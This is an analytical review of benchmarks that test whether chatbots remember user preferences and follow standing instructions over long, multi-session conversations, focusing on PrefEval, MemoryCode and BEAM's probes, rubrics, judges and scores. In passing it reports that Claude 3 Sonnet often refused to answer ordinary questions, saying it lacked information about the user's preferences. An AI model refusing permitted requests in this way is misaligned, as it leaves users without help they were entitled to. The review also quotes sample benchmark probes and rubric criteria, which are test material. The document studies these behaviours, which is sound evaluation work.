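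Only 6% of the questions, about 30, concern preferences. In one of them, the user talks about a Sony camera, a lens and a flash. In a later session the user asks for accessories for "my photography setup", and the chatbot is expected to suggest Sony-compatible ones. This is closer to testing a standing instruction, because the question doesn't mention the information that should shape the answer. But the user never asked for Sony-only suggestions; the tester inferred that the user would welcome them.

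For these questions the researchers wrote a short description of a good reply instead of a fixed answer. They told the judge that a reply need not reflect every point in the description, as long as it recalls the user's information and uses it correctly. This is sensible for a preference but would be too lenient for an instruction. The judge might well pass a budget that puts flights and hotel in categories but leaves everything else uncategorised, because it makes some use of the budget rule. BEAM, a benchmark from October 2025, instead splits the expected behaviour into criteria.

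Wu and colleagues also tested two real products, which few studies of this period did. In the first half of August 2024, five people used ChatGPT and Coze, a platform for building chatbots, through their ordinary web pages. For each of 97 questions, they typed out three to six sessions turn by turn, asked the question in a new session, and then cleared the product's memory before starting again.

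ChatGPT answered 57.7% of the questions correctly with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Coze answered 33.0% correctly with GPT-4o and 24.7% with GPT-3.5. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the complete history as text, it answered 91.8% correctly, so the products had lost much of the information it needed.

Of the four stages, Coze mostly failed at saving, as it often didn't record information that the user had given indirectly. ChatGPT usually recorded this information at once, but mostly failed to keep the wording accurate because it changed its notes while compressing them in later sessions. Both products have changed a great deal since 2024, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

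The trial also provides little evidence about instructions. Wu and colleagues report results for four types of question, none of which is preferences. The percentages fit 16, 34, 24 and 23 questions, which add up to the trial's total of 97, so the trial apparently included no preference questions.

GPT-4o correctly answered 87.0% of the benchmark's questions when it received only the relevant sessions, but 60.6% when it received the whole 115,000-token history. Replacing the sessions with summaries or extracted facts also generally lowered accuracy because details were lost, though extracted facts helped with questions that drew on several sessions.

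### Preferences and the distance to the question

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a user's preference and a later question. They chose each question so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference. If a user has said "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, a chatbot that ignores the remark will almost certainly recommend jazz.

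Each preference comes in three forms. In the simplest, the user states it in one sentence. In another, the user reveals it through a choice, such as turning down the seafood platter when offered four dinners. In the third, the user mentions it in a conversation of four to eight turns that is mainly about something else.

The researchers inserted unrelated conversations from a public collection of real chats, up to about 100,000 tokens, between the preference and the question. The model receives everything as one input, although the researchers describe it as a multi-session conversation. No product saves, rewrites or searches for anything. PrefEval therefore tests whether a model still follows a preference after the subject changes, and leaves out most of what happens when a user closes one chat and opens another.

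The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered four separate yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it violated the preference, acknowledged it, made up a preference and was helpful. When the researchers checked 200 of the verdicts by hand, 5% were wrong. From the four answers they derived four kinds of error, which are easy to illustrate with the jazz example:

- **Preference-unaware violation.** The reply recommends a jazz club and doesn't mention the preference.
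- **Hallucination.** The reply recommends a jazz club "since you love live jazz".
- **Inconsistency.** The reply notes that the user dislikes jazz, then recommends a jazz cruise.
- **Unhelpful response.** The reply breaks no preference, but offers no useful suggestions.

The main experiment tested six models from the Claude 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They followed a stated preference in 62% to 80% of replies when the input was only about 200 tokens long. This fell to 18% to 32% at 1,000 tokens, or about five turns, and to 10% to 17% at 3,000 tokens, slightly higher than the "below 10%" in the paper's abstract. They followed implied preferences less often, in 19% to 41% of replies at 200 tokens.

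This fall is far steeper than in the two studies of single conversations, where the number of turns hardly mattered. The age of the models can't fully explain the difference, since Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested models of the same generation. The inserted chats were unrelated to the preference, which probably made it seem out of date. A preference is also a weaker signal than a rule, because someone who merely dislikes jazz hasn't asked the chatbot for anything, whereas the film festival organiser said what it must never do.

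Zhao and colleagues then added a reminder after the question, asking the model to take the earlier discussion into account and give an answer "consistent with my preference". The reminder didn't say what the preference was, so the model still had to find it. The reminder raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 13% to 99% at 3,000 tokens, and from 8% to 55% at 103,000 tokens.

The researchers repeated the comparison with stronger models on a single topic, restaurants for travellers:

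| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o4-mini | 23% | 98% | 2% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

All of these models date from before 2026, and the topic has only about 56 questions, but the pattern is still informative. After ten turns, most of the models could find and use the preference almost every time, but only when reminded to look for it. After 300 turns, about 103,000 tokens, the reminder was often not enough, so many of the models probably had trouble finding the preference as well. A score without the reminder can't distinguish failing to look for the preference from failing to find it.

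The reminder is useful for diagnosis, but a question that includes it can't test whether the chatbot follows the instruction unprompted. A user who has to add "and remember what I told you" to every question gains little from a standing instruction.

Reminders and similar prompts also changed the kinds of error. Without them, the two models that the researchers analysed after ten turns mostly made generic suggestions that ignored the preference. With them, the models made fewer of these suggestions but began to invent preferences, or to acknowledge the right one and then violate it. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer, on the grounds that it lacked information about what the user liked.

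For most models, searching the conversation worked even better than the reminder. The software found the five exchanges most similar to the question and added them to the prompt. This method suits PrefEval because a preference and its question usually share a subject.

### Coding rules that change

Of these benchmarks, MemoryCode comes closest to testing standing instructions over several sessions. Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues (2025), in *From Tools to Teammates*, wrote 51 simple rules for Python code, such as "always start function names with 'g_'". They had a language model write conversations in which a mentor gives some of these rules to a new employee. The mentor presents the rules as mandatory and mixes them with talk about holidays, remote work and which video-call program to use. Sixteen of the rules can change, so "g_" may become "h_" several sessions later.

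The model under test takes the place of the new employee. After the last session, it receives a request that mentions no rule, such as "write a function that merges two sorted lists". A short program checks that every function name in the reply starts with the right letter and that the code has no syntax errors, but not that the code works correctly. There are 360 histories, with 1 to 100 sessions each.

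These rules make unusually good tests because a model would almost never follow them by accident. Cohere's Command R+ model scored below 0.01 on average when the researchers gave it the requests without any rules. A high score on MemoryCode is therefore strong evidence that the rule had an effect, unlike a neatly categorised budget, which a model might produce without being told to.

The researchers gave each model a single rule, then one whole session, then the full history. In a single session it had to follow every rule introduced there to pass. The scores, from 0 to 1, were:

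| Model | One rule alone | One session | Fewer than 15 sessions | More than 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Command R+ | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

These models are from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better, but the comparison along each row is still useful. GPT-4o could follow the rules and pick them out of a full session. It failed when it had to do this over dozens of sessions, although even the longest history, at 63,000 tokens, fits into the input of every model in the study. As in PrefEval, all the sessions are in one input, so no memory store was involved.

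Rakotonirina and colleagues tested whether irrelevant talk was causing the low scores by removing it and giving Command R+ only the list of rules and changes, in order. The scores barely improved. Searching for the relevant sessions didn't help with long histories either. The researchers conclude that the main problem is reasoning over a long chain of instructions, and that retrieval plays a smaller part. They also found that scores were lower for rules that had changed more times, and that GPT-4o did worse on unusual rules than on common ones such as adding documentation to functions.

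Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on Command R+, which was much weaker than GPT-4o even on a single session. "Reasoning" may also be too strong a word. A long history contains about 25 different rules and 17 changes on average, so some of the failures could come from having many more rules to keep apart than in a short history, even if none of the rules changed.

In PrefEval, by contrast, Claude 3 Sonnet became more likely to follow a user's first preference when the user stated more preferences on other topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the additional preferences drew the model's attention to preferences in general. The two findings are compatible, since preferences such as a dislike of jazz and a seafood allergy don't interfere with each other. In MemoryCode, however, one function may have to satisfy several rules about names, comments and error handling at once.

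The MemoryCode scores for long histories therefore probably understate how well a chatbot would follow two or three standing instructions. They are more relevant to a user who has been correcting a chatbot's style for a year.

### Repeating a rule and following it

In PrefEval's inconsistency errors, models stated a preference and violated it in the same reply. Zhu and Yuan directly measured the gap between stating an instruction and following it. They made two copies of a conversation, asked the probe in one and asked the model to list its active instructions in the other. With a single copy, the request for a list could have reminded the model of its instructions, or the reply to the probe could have influenced the list.

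Let b be 1 if the model's behaviour passes and 0 if it fails, and let r be 1 if the model can restate the rule and 0 if it can't. The two kinds of mismatch are then

SIC⁺ = share of probes with r = 1 and b = 0,

SIC⁻ = share of probes with r = 0 and b = 1.

SIC stands for "state integrity collapse", the researchers' name for this gap between knowing a rule and applying it. SIC⁺ counts rules the model can repeat but doesn't follow, and SIC⁻ counts rules it follows but can't or won't repeat.

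In the main experiment, the researchers asked the models the recall question only after a reply had failed. The models restated the rule correctly in 70 of these 79 cases (88.6%), or 27 of 32 (84.4%) excluding Gemini. A test that only asked models to repeat their instructions would have missed most of these failures.

The figure needs some caution because the study's definition of failure includes replies that respect the rule but answer the question badly. In a separate check of 70 replies, the models respected the rule in 57, but only 40 both respected it and answered the question adequately. Some of the 70 "recalled but violated" cases may therefore be poor answers that broke no rule, although the judge's instructions in the appendix mention only the rule.

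In that smaller check, the researchers asked the models the recall question in every case, whether the reply had passed or failed. The result was nearly the reverse of the headline result. Only three replies broke a rule the model could repeat, while ten followed a rule the model didn't repeat. Six of those ten came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule required every response to end with its exact word count in brackets. GPT-5.4-mini restated this rule correctly but left the count out of its answer, whereas Claude included a count but refused to say what its instructions were. Claude may have treated them as confidential because they were in a system message.

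So the recall question can't replace the probe, because a chatbot may recall the rule without following it, or may follow the rule even though it answers "I have no such instruction."

Zhu and Yuan also restated the full rule after each failure and ordered the model to resume following it. This fully restored the required behaviour in 49 of the 79 cases. In the other 30, the model had just read the rule and still did not fully comply, so a perfect memory would not have been enough.

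## October 2025: how BEAM turns a planted instruction into scored criteria

A short program can check whether a chatbot follows MemoryCode's rules, but checking a rule such as "give costs by category when I ask about budgets" takes criteria and a judge. The test also needs a long history in which the user states the rule once and then moves on. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) combine these in BEAM, a benchmark for long-term memory. They present instruction following as one of three abilities that BEAM adds to those in earlier memory benchmarks. They mention MemoryCode but note that it covers only one domain.

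BEAM has 100 artificial conversations in 19 domains, from cooking and trip planning to mathematics, and 2,000 probes. Each conversation has 20 probes, two for each of ten abilities. One of these abilities is following standing instructions, so 200 probes test it. The conversations come in four lengths: about 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens. The user sends an average of 144 messages in the shortest conversations and 10,435 in the longest.

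*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) tests a memory system on the shortest conversations and reports that there are 20 of them. The scores Tavakoli and colleagues published are consistent with 35 conversations at each of the two middle lengths and 10 at the longest, 10 million tokens. If so, only 20 instruction probes test memory at that length.

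### A plan with a planted line

Language models write nearly all the text, starting from a plan. People choose the domains, GPT-4.1 proposes titles and themes, and people remove the ones that are too similar. Each conversation gets an invented user with an age, a job, a personality, a family and friends. A model then writes a story in dated stages, each a list of short statements about what the user does, decides or runs into.

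In one of the published plans, a 52-year-old secretary in Luxembourg uses the programming language Python to automate his social media posts. The plan has ten stages, dated from March 1 to July 20, 2024. He starts by setting up his software and designing a database, and finishes launching the system in the last stage.

Such a plan contains many facts but may contain no standing instructions. GPT-4.1 therefore goes through it a second time and adds three lines to each stage. One changes an earlier fact, another contradicts an earlier statement, and the third, labeled "User Instruction", gives a rule. The secretary's first rule is "Always include exact API version numbers when I ask about integration details." Tavakoli and colleagues use a separate pass because having a model write everything at once produced worse plans and covered the abilities these lines test less reliably.

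The prompt for the second pass prescribes the form of the rule: "Always [action] when I ask about [condition]". The "when" clause is mandatory because, according to the prompt, it makes the rule testable. This is sensible, since it tells the probe writer what to ask about, but it also means that every BEAM instruction should have a trigger. The budget rule fits the form almost word for word, but "Never use bullet points" doesn't. A ban can be included only if it has a trigger, as in "Always leave out brand names when I ask about laptops". BEAM is therefore a much better test for rules like the budget rule than for rules that apply to every reply.

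BEAM's conversations contain more instructions than it tests. The shortest conversations have three to five stages, and so three to five instructions. Those of 500,000 and 1 million tokens have ten of each. The longest have ten linked plans of ten stages each, which should give about 100 instructions, but BEAM tests only two of them.

BEAM also isn't designed to have the user take back a rule. The line that changes an earlier fact must alter a number, date or similar detail from the original plan, which doesn't include the added instructions. A model that applied every rule forever would lose no points on BEAM for doing so, although it would annoy a real user who had changed their mind.

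Next, Llama 3.3 70B turns the plan into user messages, a few lines at a time, because it tended to repeat itself when given a whole stage. Its prompt requires every detail to appear exactly once, so the user should state each rule only once. After each message, the model writes the number of the plan line it came from, so the researchers can find where in the conversation the user gives each rule.

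One model then plays the assistant in the conversation, and another plays the user, answering the assistant's questions and asking follow-up questions. Each kind of exchange stops after two rounds to keep the models from repeating themselves.

### Dated stages in place of sessions

The secretary's conversation spans almost five months but takes place in a single chat. AgentScope's *BEAM Benchmark*, a guide to running the test on memory software, describes each case as a very long chat history split into batches. Each stage therefore simulates a new session by advancing the date and the story within the same continuous text.

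The formal definition of the test reflects this. Let T = (t₁, …, tₙ) be the turns of the conversation. The tester adds the probe x as turn n + 1, and the system π produces the reply

ŷ = π(x; T).

The test starts from the conversation itself, T, rather than a product's memory store. It covers how the rule is saved, shortened and supplied only if the tester puts a memory system between the conversation and the model.

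PrefEval and MemoryCode simplify sessions in the same way, but BEAM has more realistic material between the rule and the probe. PrefEval fills the gap with other users' chats on unrelated subjects. Tavakoli and colleagues object to histories that join short sessions from different users, because abrupt changes of subject make the parts easy to tell apart. In BEAM, the same user keeps talking after giving a rule about budgeting, and may well discuss mortgages and repair bills. That probably makes the rule harder to find by searching, since many other passages also mention money.

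The distance between an instruction and its probe varies greatly. In each stage of the plan, the instruction comes after all the ordinary lines, and the probe comes after the whole conversation. An instruction from the first of ten stages is followed by nine more stages, while one from the last stage may come only a few messages before the probe. The prompt that selects instructions takes them from every stage, whereas several of the prompts for other abilities favour early stages.

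In BEAM's 500,000-token conversations, 11.85% of the information needed for the probes is in the last tenth of the conversation. The paper reports this figure for all ten abilities combined and gives no separate figure for instructions. A chatbot that follows an instruction in a million-token conversation may therefore not have had to retain it for the full million tokens.

### From the planted line to a probe

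GPT-4.1-mini reads the plan and copies every line labeled "User Instruction". It then receives each line with the matching part of the conversation and writes a probe, a candidate answer and a list of the messages that support the answer. A person discards probes that are invalid or unsupported by the conversation, corrects small errors and keeps two probes for each ability.

Annotators then write the rubric as a set of criteria, which BEAM calls "nuggets". Each nugget should cover a single point and make sense by itself. For an instruction, the annotators start from the rule and the expected compliance, split the expected compliance into nuggets, and begin each one with a fixed phrase such as "LLM response should contain". The two annotators had a background in computer science and trained beforehand by working through examples together and discussing unclear cases.

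The paper reproduces the benchmark's prompts but omits the one Tavakoli and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini to write the instruction probes. Under that prompt's caption, it prints the selection prompt a second time. Anyone who wants to add probes in the same style could look for the missing prompt in the project's public code repository.

The prompt for preference probes is probably similar, because preference items and instruction items have matching fields, including one for expected compliance. It requires a "completely neutral" question. Before writing the question, the model must list every word related to the preference, including synonyms, and then check that the question contains none of them. The chatbot should know about the preference only from the earlier conversation.

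The same rule applies to an instruction probe, except that the question has to touch on the trigger, or the instruction wouldn't apply. Only the required action must be left out. The secretary can ask how to connect his program to Instagram, but he mustn't mention version numbers.

Even with this rule, a probe can reveal much of the expected answer. In one of the paper's preference items, the user likes methodical, data-driven decisions. In the probe, the user asks how to compare several properties and ends with "What steps would you suggest I take?" The ideal answer is a structured, step-by-step process, which is more or less what the user has just requested.

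### The budgeting item

BEAM's published example of an instruction item seems to come from a conversation with someone who wants to invest in rental property in Turkey. It has four parts:

- The instruction is "Always provide detailed financial breakdowns when I ask about budgeting decisions."
- The probe is "How should I allocate my funds for the upcoming quarter?"
- According to the expected compliance, the reply should include "itemized costs, specific amounts for different categories, and detailed breakdown", and not just a total.
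- The rubric has three criteria. The reply should contain an "itemized list of costs", a "category-by-category breakdown" and a "detailed cost analysis".

The probe passes the no-hint test, at least literally, because it contains none of the words "detailed", "financial" and "breakdown". It also omits "budgeting", so the model has to recognise that allocating funds is a budgeting decision. Most people would agree that it is, but a model could remember the rule perfectly and still treat investments as outside it.

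The rubric is weaker than the expected compliance. It omits the "specific amounts", which were the most concrete part and the easiest to check. Its criteria also overlap. A list of costs under headings such as "renovation" and "legal fees" is both an itemized list and a category-by-category breakdown, and it would almost certainly count as a "detailed cost analysis" too, unless the judge applies a different definition of analysis.

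The same expected compliance could give these criteria instead:

- The reply names individual costs, such as a survey fee.
- The reply groups the spending under at least two headings, such as "renovation".
- The reply gives an amount of money for at least two parts of the spending.

A response can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others. "Pay for the survey, the lawyer and the new wiring" meets only the first, "half for renovation, half in reserve" only the second, and "spend $20,000 in each of the next three months" only the third. A judge can also score each criterion with a yes or no.

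The third criterion creates a new difficulty, because the model may need to know how much money there is. In the paper's examples of fact probes, the investor sets aside $50,000 at first and $60,000 later. A model that has forgotten both figures can follow the rule only by assuming a sum. A careful model might ask the user instead, and would then fail the criterion even though it remembered the rule. Perhaps the annotators dropped the amounts for this reason, though the paper doesn't explain the change. A simple solution is to state the sum in the probe without hinting at the breakdown: "How should I allocate my $60,000 for the upcoming quarter?"

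### How the judge marks a reply

BEAM's judge receives the probe, one criterion and the reply. It doesn't see the instruction, the other criteria or the conversation. As in MultiChallenge, the judge therefore doesn't have to search a long history for the rule. However, any part of the instruction that the criteria leave out isn't tested.

The prompt first requires the reply to be relevant, so a reply that doesn't address the probe scores 0, whatever else it contains. This matters most for what the prompt calls negative constraints, which forbid something. A reply meets one only if it answers the question and leaves out the forbidden element. Without the relevance requirement, "I'm not sure, could you tell me more?" would pass a ban on brand names, because it contains none.

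The judge then chooses one of three scores:

| Score | Criterion that requires something | Criterion that forbids something |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The element is there and correct | The reply answers the question and the element is absent |
| 0.5 | The element is there, but incomplete or slightly wrong | The reply mostly avoids the element, with a minor violation |
| 0 | The element is missing or wrong | The element is there, or the reply doesn't answer the question |

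The middle score makes sense for a list of costs that leaves out one item, but much less sense when the instruction is a ban. If a user with an allergy has told the chatbot to leave gluten out of recipes, a recipe with one spoonful of flour shouldn't earn partial credit.

The judge should go by meaning, not exact wording, so "$68k" and "sixty-eight thousand dollars" count as the same amount. It should also ignore tone, length and politeness, and consider format only if the criterion explicitly demands one. Suppose the rule is "Always use a table when I ask about flights" and an annotator writes the criterion "LLM response should contain: departure times and prices". A reply that gives the times and prices in ordinary paragraphs would then score 1, although it breaks the rule. The criterion has to include the word "table", because the judge isn't given that requirement anywhere else.

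The prompt also covers criteria that join several elements with "and" or commas. The judge gives 1 if all the elements are present, 0.5 if some are, and 0 if none are. A rubric of atomic criteria shouldn't need this rule. The rule also hides large differences, since a reply with one element out of five gets the same 0.5 as a reply with four. With five separate criteria, the two replies would score 0.2 and 0.8.

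### Three replies to the budgeting probe

Suppose the investor has $60,000 and three chatbots answer the probe. The first allocates $24,000 for renovation ($15,000 for a kitchen and $9,000 for wiring), $6,000 for purchase costs ($1,000 for a survey and $5,000 for a lawyer) and $30,000 in reserve. The second recommends 40% for renovation, 10% for purchase costs and 50% in reserve. The third advises the user to keep a cushion, avoid taking on too much and review the plan every month.

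The score for a probe is the mean of its criterion scores,

s = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n,

where each g is 0, 0.5 or 1. A reasonable judge could score the three replies like this:

| Reply | Itemized list | Categories | Cost analysis | Mean | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts by category | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentages only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| General advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

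The second reply gets half credit for the list, because it says where the money should go but gives no costs. It gets full credit for the categories and half for the analysis, which has proportions but no prices. The third reply is on topic, so the relevance rule doesn't affect it, but it scores 0 because it contains none of the three things.

Averaged over the three replies, the score is 0.56 with BEAM's method and 0.33 with all-or-nothing scoring. The whole difference comes from the reply that gives three percentages. Its score of 0.67 seems generous, since a user who had asked for detailed financial breakdowns would probably not be satisfied with it. The rubric's criteria overlap, so the same three headings earn the reply some credit on every criterion. On the rewritten criteria, it would meet only the one about headings and score 0.33.

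The middle score also leaves a lot to the judge's discretion. A strict judge might give the second reply 0, 1 and 0, because it neither names nor analyses any costs. A lenient one might give 1, 1 and 1, because the reply lists and divides the spending. The mean could therefore range from 0.33 to 1 without either judge clearly misreading the rubric. ResearchRubrics similarly found that people and judges agreed less when they could choose a middle grade.

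Many of the real rubrics are probably shorter than this one. The shortest conversations have 40 instruction probes in total. If each probe had a single criterion, every average would be a multiple of 0.5/40 = 0.0125. All the instruction scores that Tavakoli and colleagues report for this length fit that pattern when cut to three decimals, but their preference scores for the same length don't. The longest conversations have 20 instruction probes, and their instruction scores fit the corresponding pattern of multiples of 0.025. The instruction scores for the two middle lengths don't fit the pattern for their probe counts.

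At the shortest and longest conversation lengths, most or all of the instruction probes seem to have only one criterion. For these probes, splitting the expected behaviour into criteria has no effect on the score, and a response can get partial credit only if the judge gives that one criterion 0.5.

### No published check of the judge against people

Tavakoli and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's scores and human scores. Their human ratings cover the quality of the conversations, which two annotators scored on average 4.53 out of 5 for coherence, 4.57 for realism and 4.64 for depth. The annotators' agreement (kappa) on a trial set of 20 conversations was between 0.70 and 0.78. Because the conversations were too long to read in full, the annotators read 25 turns from each of the beginning, middle and end, plus some random turns in between.

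These ratings are good evidence that the conversations are believable, but they don't show whether the judge would recognise a detailed cost analysis. The paper gives no agreement figures for the rubrics. Two annotators might well have split the same expected compliance into different criteria, and the loss of "specific amounts" suggests that such differences matter.

MultiChallenge's results give some reason to trust BEAM's judge. The judge in MultiChallenge agreed with people far more often once it had a narrow question to answer, and BEAM's judge has one too. But it is much easier to judge whether a recipe contains nuts than whether a cost analysis is detailed.

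The choice of judge also affects whether results are comparable. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* used GPT-4o-mini to judge replies on BEAM, but another group can run the same judging prompt on a stronger model. Two papers can therefore report different scores for equally good replies to the same probes.

A basic check of the judge would take little work, because BEAM has only 200 instruction probes. People could score one model's replies to all of them and compare their scores with the judge's. The replies would need to include enough clear violations, because judges tend to miss violations more often than they report false ones.

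### Passing without the rule

The budgeting probe has a more basic weakness than its rubric. As with the Lisbon budget, a chatbot would probably list categories even if it had never been given the rule, because allocating funds means dividing them among uses. It might also add amounts if it knew the total.

Tavakoli and colleagues compare models that read the conversation, models that search it and models with a more elaborate memory. All of these receive some part of the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how many probes a model would pass without it. A floor run, which gives the same probe to a model that never received the instruction, would measure this. The MemoryCode researchers ran a similar check by also giving a model the requests without the rules.

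Some BEAM instructions should do better on such a test. For example, few chatbots would give exact version numbers every time a user asked how to connect two programs without being told to. The best instructions for this purpose are slightly odd ones, such as "Always give costs in Turkish lira and in US dollars when I ask about repairs", which a judge could easily check and a model would rarely follow by accident.

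The model under test can also pick up the behaviour from examples in the conversation. The model that plays the assistant receives the earlier stages of the plan, including the instructions, but its prompt does not tell it to follow them. If it happens to follow the budgeting rule, the conversation will contain several detailed breakdowns, and the model under test can copy their style without using the user's instruction.

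If the scripted assistant ignores the rule, the conversation will instead contain several budget answers that break it, and the user won't seem to mind. A model tested on that conversation might reasonably treat the rule as no longer in force. The paper doesn't report how often the scripted assistant followed the planted instructions. A tester could measure this by applying each rubric to the scripted assistant's replies.

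The rule in the conversation may also differ from the rule in the plan. The published item gives the instruction in the plan's fixed form, but Llama writes the user's actual message, and its prompt asks for casual language, with words such as "kinda" and "um", and above all for questions. "Always provide detailed financial breakdowns" could become "Can you give me, like, a detailed breakdown of this?", which is a request about one budget rather than a standing instruction. The human annotators should catch such cases, since they look for probes that the conversation doesn't support. A tester who reuses BEAM should still read the message before blaming a model for ignoring it.

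### Failing for lack of a fact

Another published item has the opposite problem, because a model may fail it for reasons unrelated to the instruction. The user's rule is "Always provide the number of team members involved when I ask about mentoring activities," and the probe asks about the user's recent mentoring activities. The correct answer "mentions number of team members", which is in effect a one-criterion rubric.

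Tavakoli and colleagues use this item to compare two versions of LIGHT, their own memory system. LIGHT gives the model passages found by searching the conversation, the most recent messages, and relevant parts of running notes called a scratchpad. With the scratchpad, the model answered "Mentoring 3 junior editors" and passed. Without it, the model replied that the context mentioned no recent mentoring activities, and failed.

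The researchers see this as evidence that the notes preserve the user's instructions. The notes contained the instruction, but they also recorded that the user was mentoring three junior editors. The model without the notes had no record of any mentoring, so it couldn't have given a number even if it had recalled the rule word for word. It failed at least partly because it couldn't recall a fact.

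The successful reply is just as hard to interpret. "Three junior editors" is a natural way to describe the mentoring, so a model that knew the fact but not the rule might easily have used the same words. The comparison shows that the notes helped, but it can't separate the effect of the note about the rule from that of the note about the editors.

The judge can't check the number either, because it has only a criterion that calls for a number of team members, without the conversation or the correct figure. A wrong answer such as "Mentoring 5 junior editors" would probably score 1. If the criterion specified "three", the judge could catch the error, but the item would even more clearly test recall of the fact.

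The tester can separate the two by putting the fact in the probe, as with the $60,000: "I'm mentoring Ana, Ben and Chloe this spring. Can you write two sentences about my mentoring for my annual review?" A model that has retained the rule should mention that there are three people, while one that hasn't might just repeat the names or leave them out. The tester can also keep the original probe and, in a copy of the conversation, ask about the fact separately: "How many people am I mentoring?" If the model answers that correctly but leaves the number out of its reply to the probe, failure to recall the fact can't explain the omission.

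## BEAM's results and the two ways an instruction fails

In the simplest BEAM setup, a model receives as much of the conversation as its input can hold, followed by the probe. Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models this way, all of them now old. Their average scores on the instruction probes, from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
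|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.400 | 0.304 | 0.383 | 0.175 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.440 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.425 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.075 |

Every model scored lowest in the longest conversations, but only Gemini's and GPT-4.1-nano's scores fell with each increase in length. Qwen's score recovered between 500,000 and 1 million tokens, and Llama's was highest at 1 million.

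### Conversations that don't fit

None of these models can read 10 million tokens, so the researchers gave each one the most recent part that fit. For Gemini and GPT-4.1-nano, which accept 1 million tokens, this was about the last tenth of the conversation. Across all ten abilities, that tenth contains only 2.41% of the information needed for BEAM's probes. The two models therefore probably almost never received the rule, and their scores are poor evidence of whether they would have followed it.

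The runs at 10 million tokens are more useful as an unintended floor, an estimate of how often a model passes without the rule. Gemini scored 0.025 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.075, which suggests that such passes are rare on these particular probes.

Qwen's results at 1 million tokens suggest the opposite. Its input held only 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the conversation. If the researchers cut these conversations as they did the longest ones, Qwen received the last of the ten stages and the end of the ninth. Each stage has one rule near its end, so Qwen would have received the rule for about a fifth of the probes, assuming the probes draw evenly on all ten stages. Yet it scored 0.383 on these probes, almost as high as in the shortest conversations. Over the same range, its score for recalling facts fell from 0.425 to 0.138, as expected of a model missing most of the conversation.

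Many of the probes at this length may be like the budgeting item, which a model can pass at least partly without the rule. The selected rules may also have come mostly from late stages, or Qwen may have copied the style of the scripted assistant's last replies. A proper floor run would settle the question.

### How many probes there are

Each score is based on few probes: 40 in the shortest conversations, apparently 70 at each of the two middle lengths, and 20 in the longest. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), a report on a commercial memory system, give question counts that confirm the numbers for 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, Gemini's score of 0.025 is half a point out of 20.

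The standard error shows how far a score would typically move if the researchers drew a new set of similar probes. For a score p on n probes that a model either passes or fails, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Llama's score of 0.250 on 20 probes has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.10. The range within two standard errors of that score, about 0.06 to 0.44, includes Llama's 0.412 in the shortest conversations. Half marks make the true error slightly smaller, but Llama's decline could still be chance. The declines of Gemini and GPT-4.1-nano are more than three times the standard error of the difference, so they are almost certainly real. The improvements at 1 million tokens could easily be chance.

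### What LIGHT adds

Tavakoli and colleagues also tested plain search, which gives the model the five exchanges most similar to the probe, and their memory system LIGHT, which adds recent messages and running notes to its search results. LIGHT prepares the search results and the notes as follows:

- **Search results.** After each exchange, a model writes a summary and a list of names and details. LIGHT compares these with the probe and retrieves the original exchanges that match best, normally five.
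- **Running notes.** A model adds the important points of each exchange to the scratchpad. When this exceeds 30,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano shortens it to 15,000. Before the reply, another model checks each part of the notes and keeps only what is relevant to the probe.

In symbols, the reply is

y = π(x, E, W, Sₓ),

where π is the model, x the probe, E the search results, W the recent messages and Sₓ the relevant notes.

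The instruction scores were as follows, with plain search before the slash and LIGHT after it:

| Model | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.375 / 0.362 | 0.350 / 0.295 | 0.300 / 0.419 | 0.200 / 0.350 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.375 / 0.412 | 0.447 / 0.390 | 0.338 / 0.433 | 0.350 / 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.287 / 0.362 | 0.334 / 0.280 | 0.290 / 0.380 | 0.125 / 0.250 |
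| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.350 / 0.400 | 0.286 / 0.342 | 0.271 / 0.394 | 0.175 / 0.250 |

LIGHT helped most in the longest conversations, where the average score across the four models rose from 0.13 with the cut-off history to 0.34. In the shortest conversations it made almost no difference on average (0.38 with and without it), and Qwen and GPT-4.1-nano did slightly better with the whole conversation than with LIGHT. At 500,000 tokens, plain search beat LIGHT for three of the four models.

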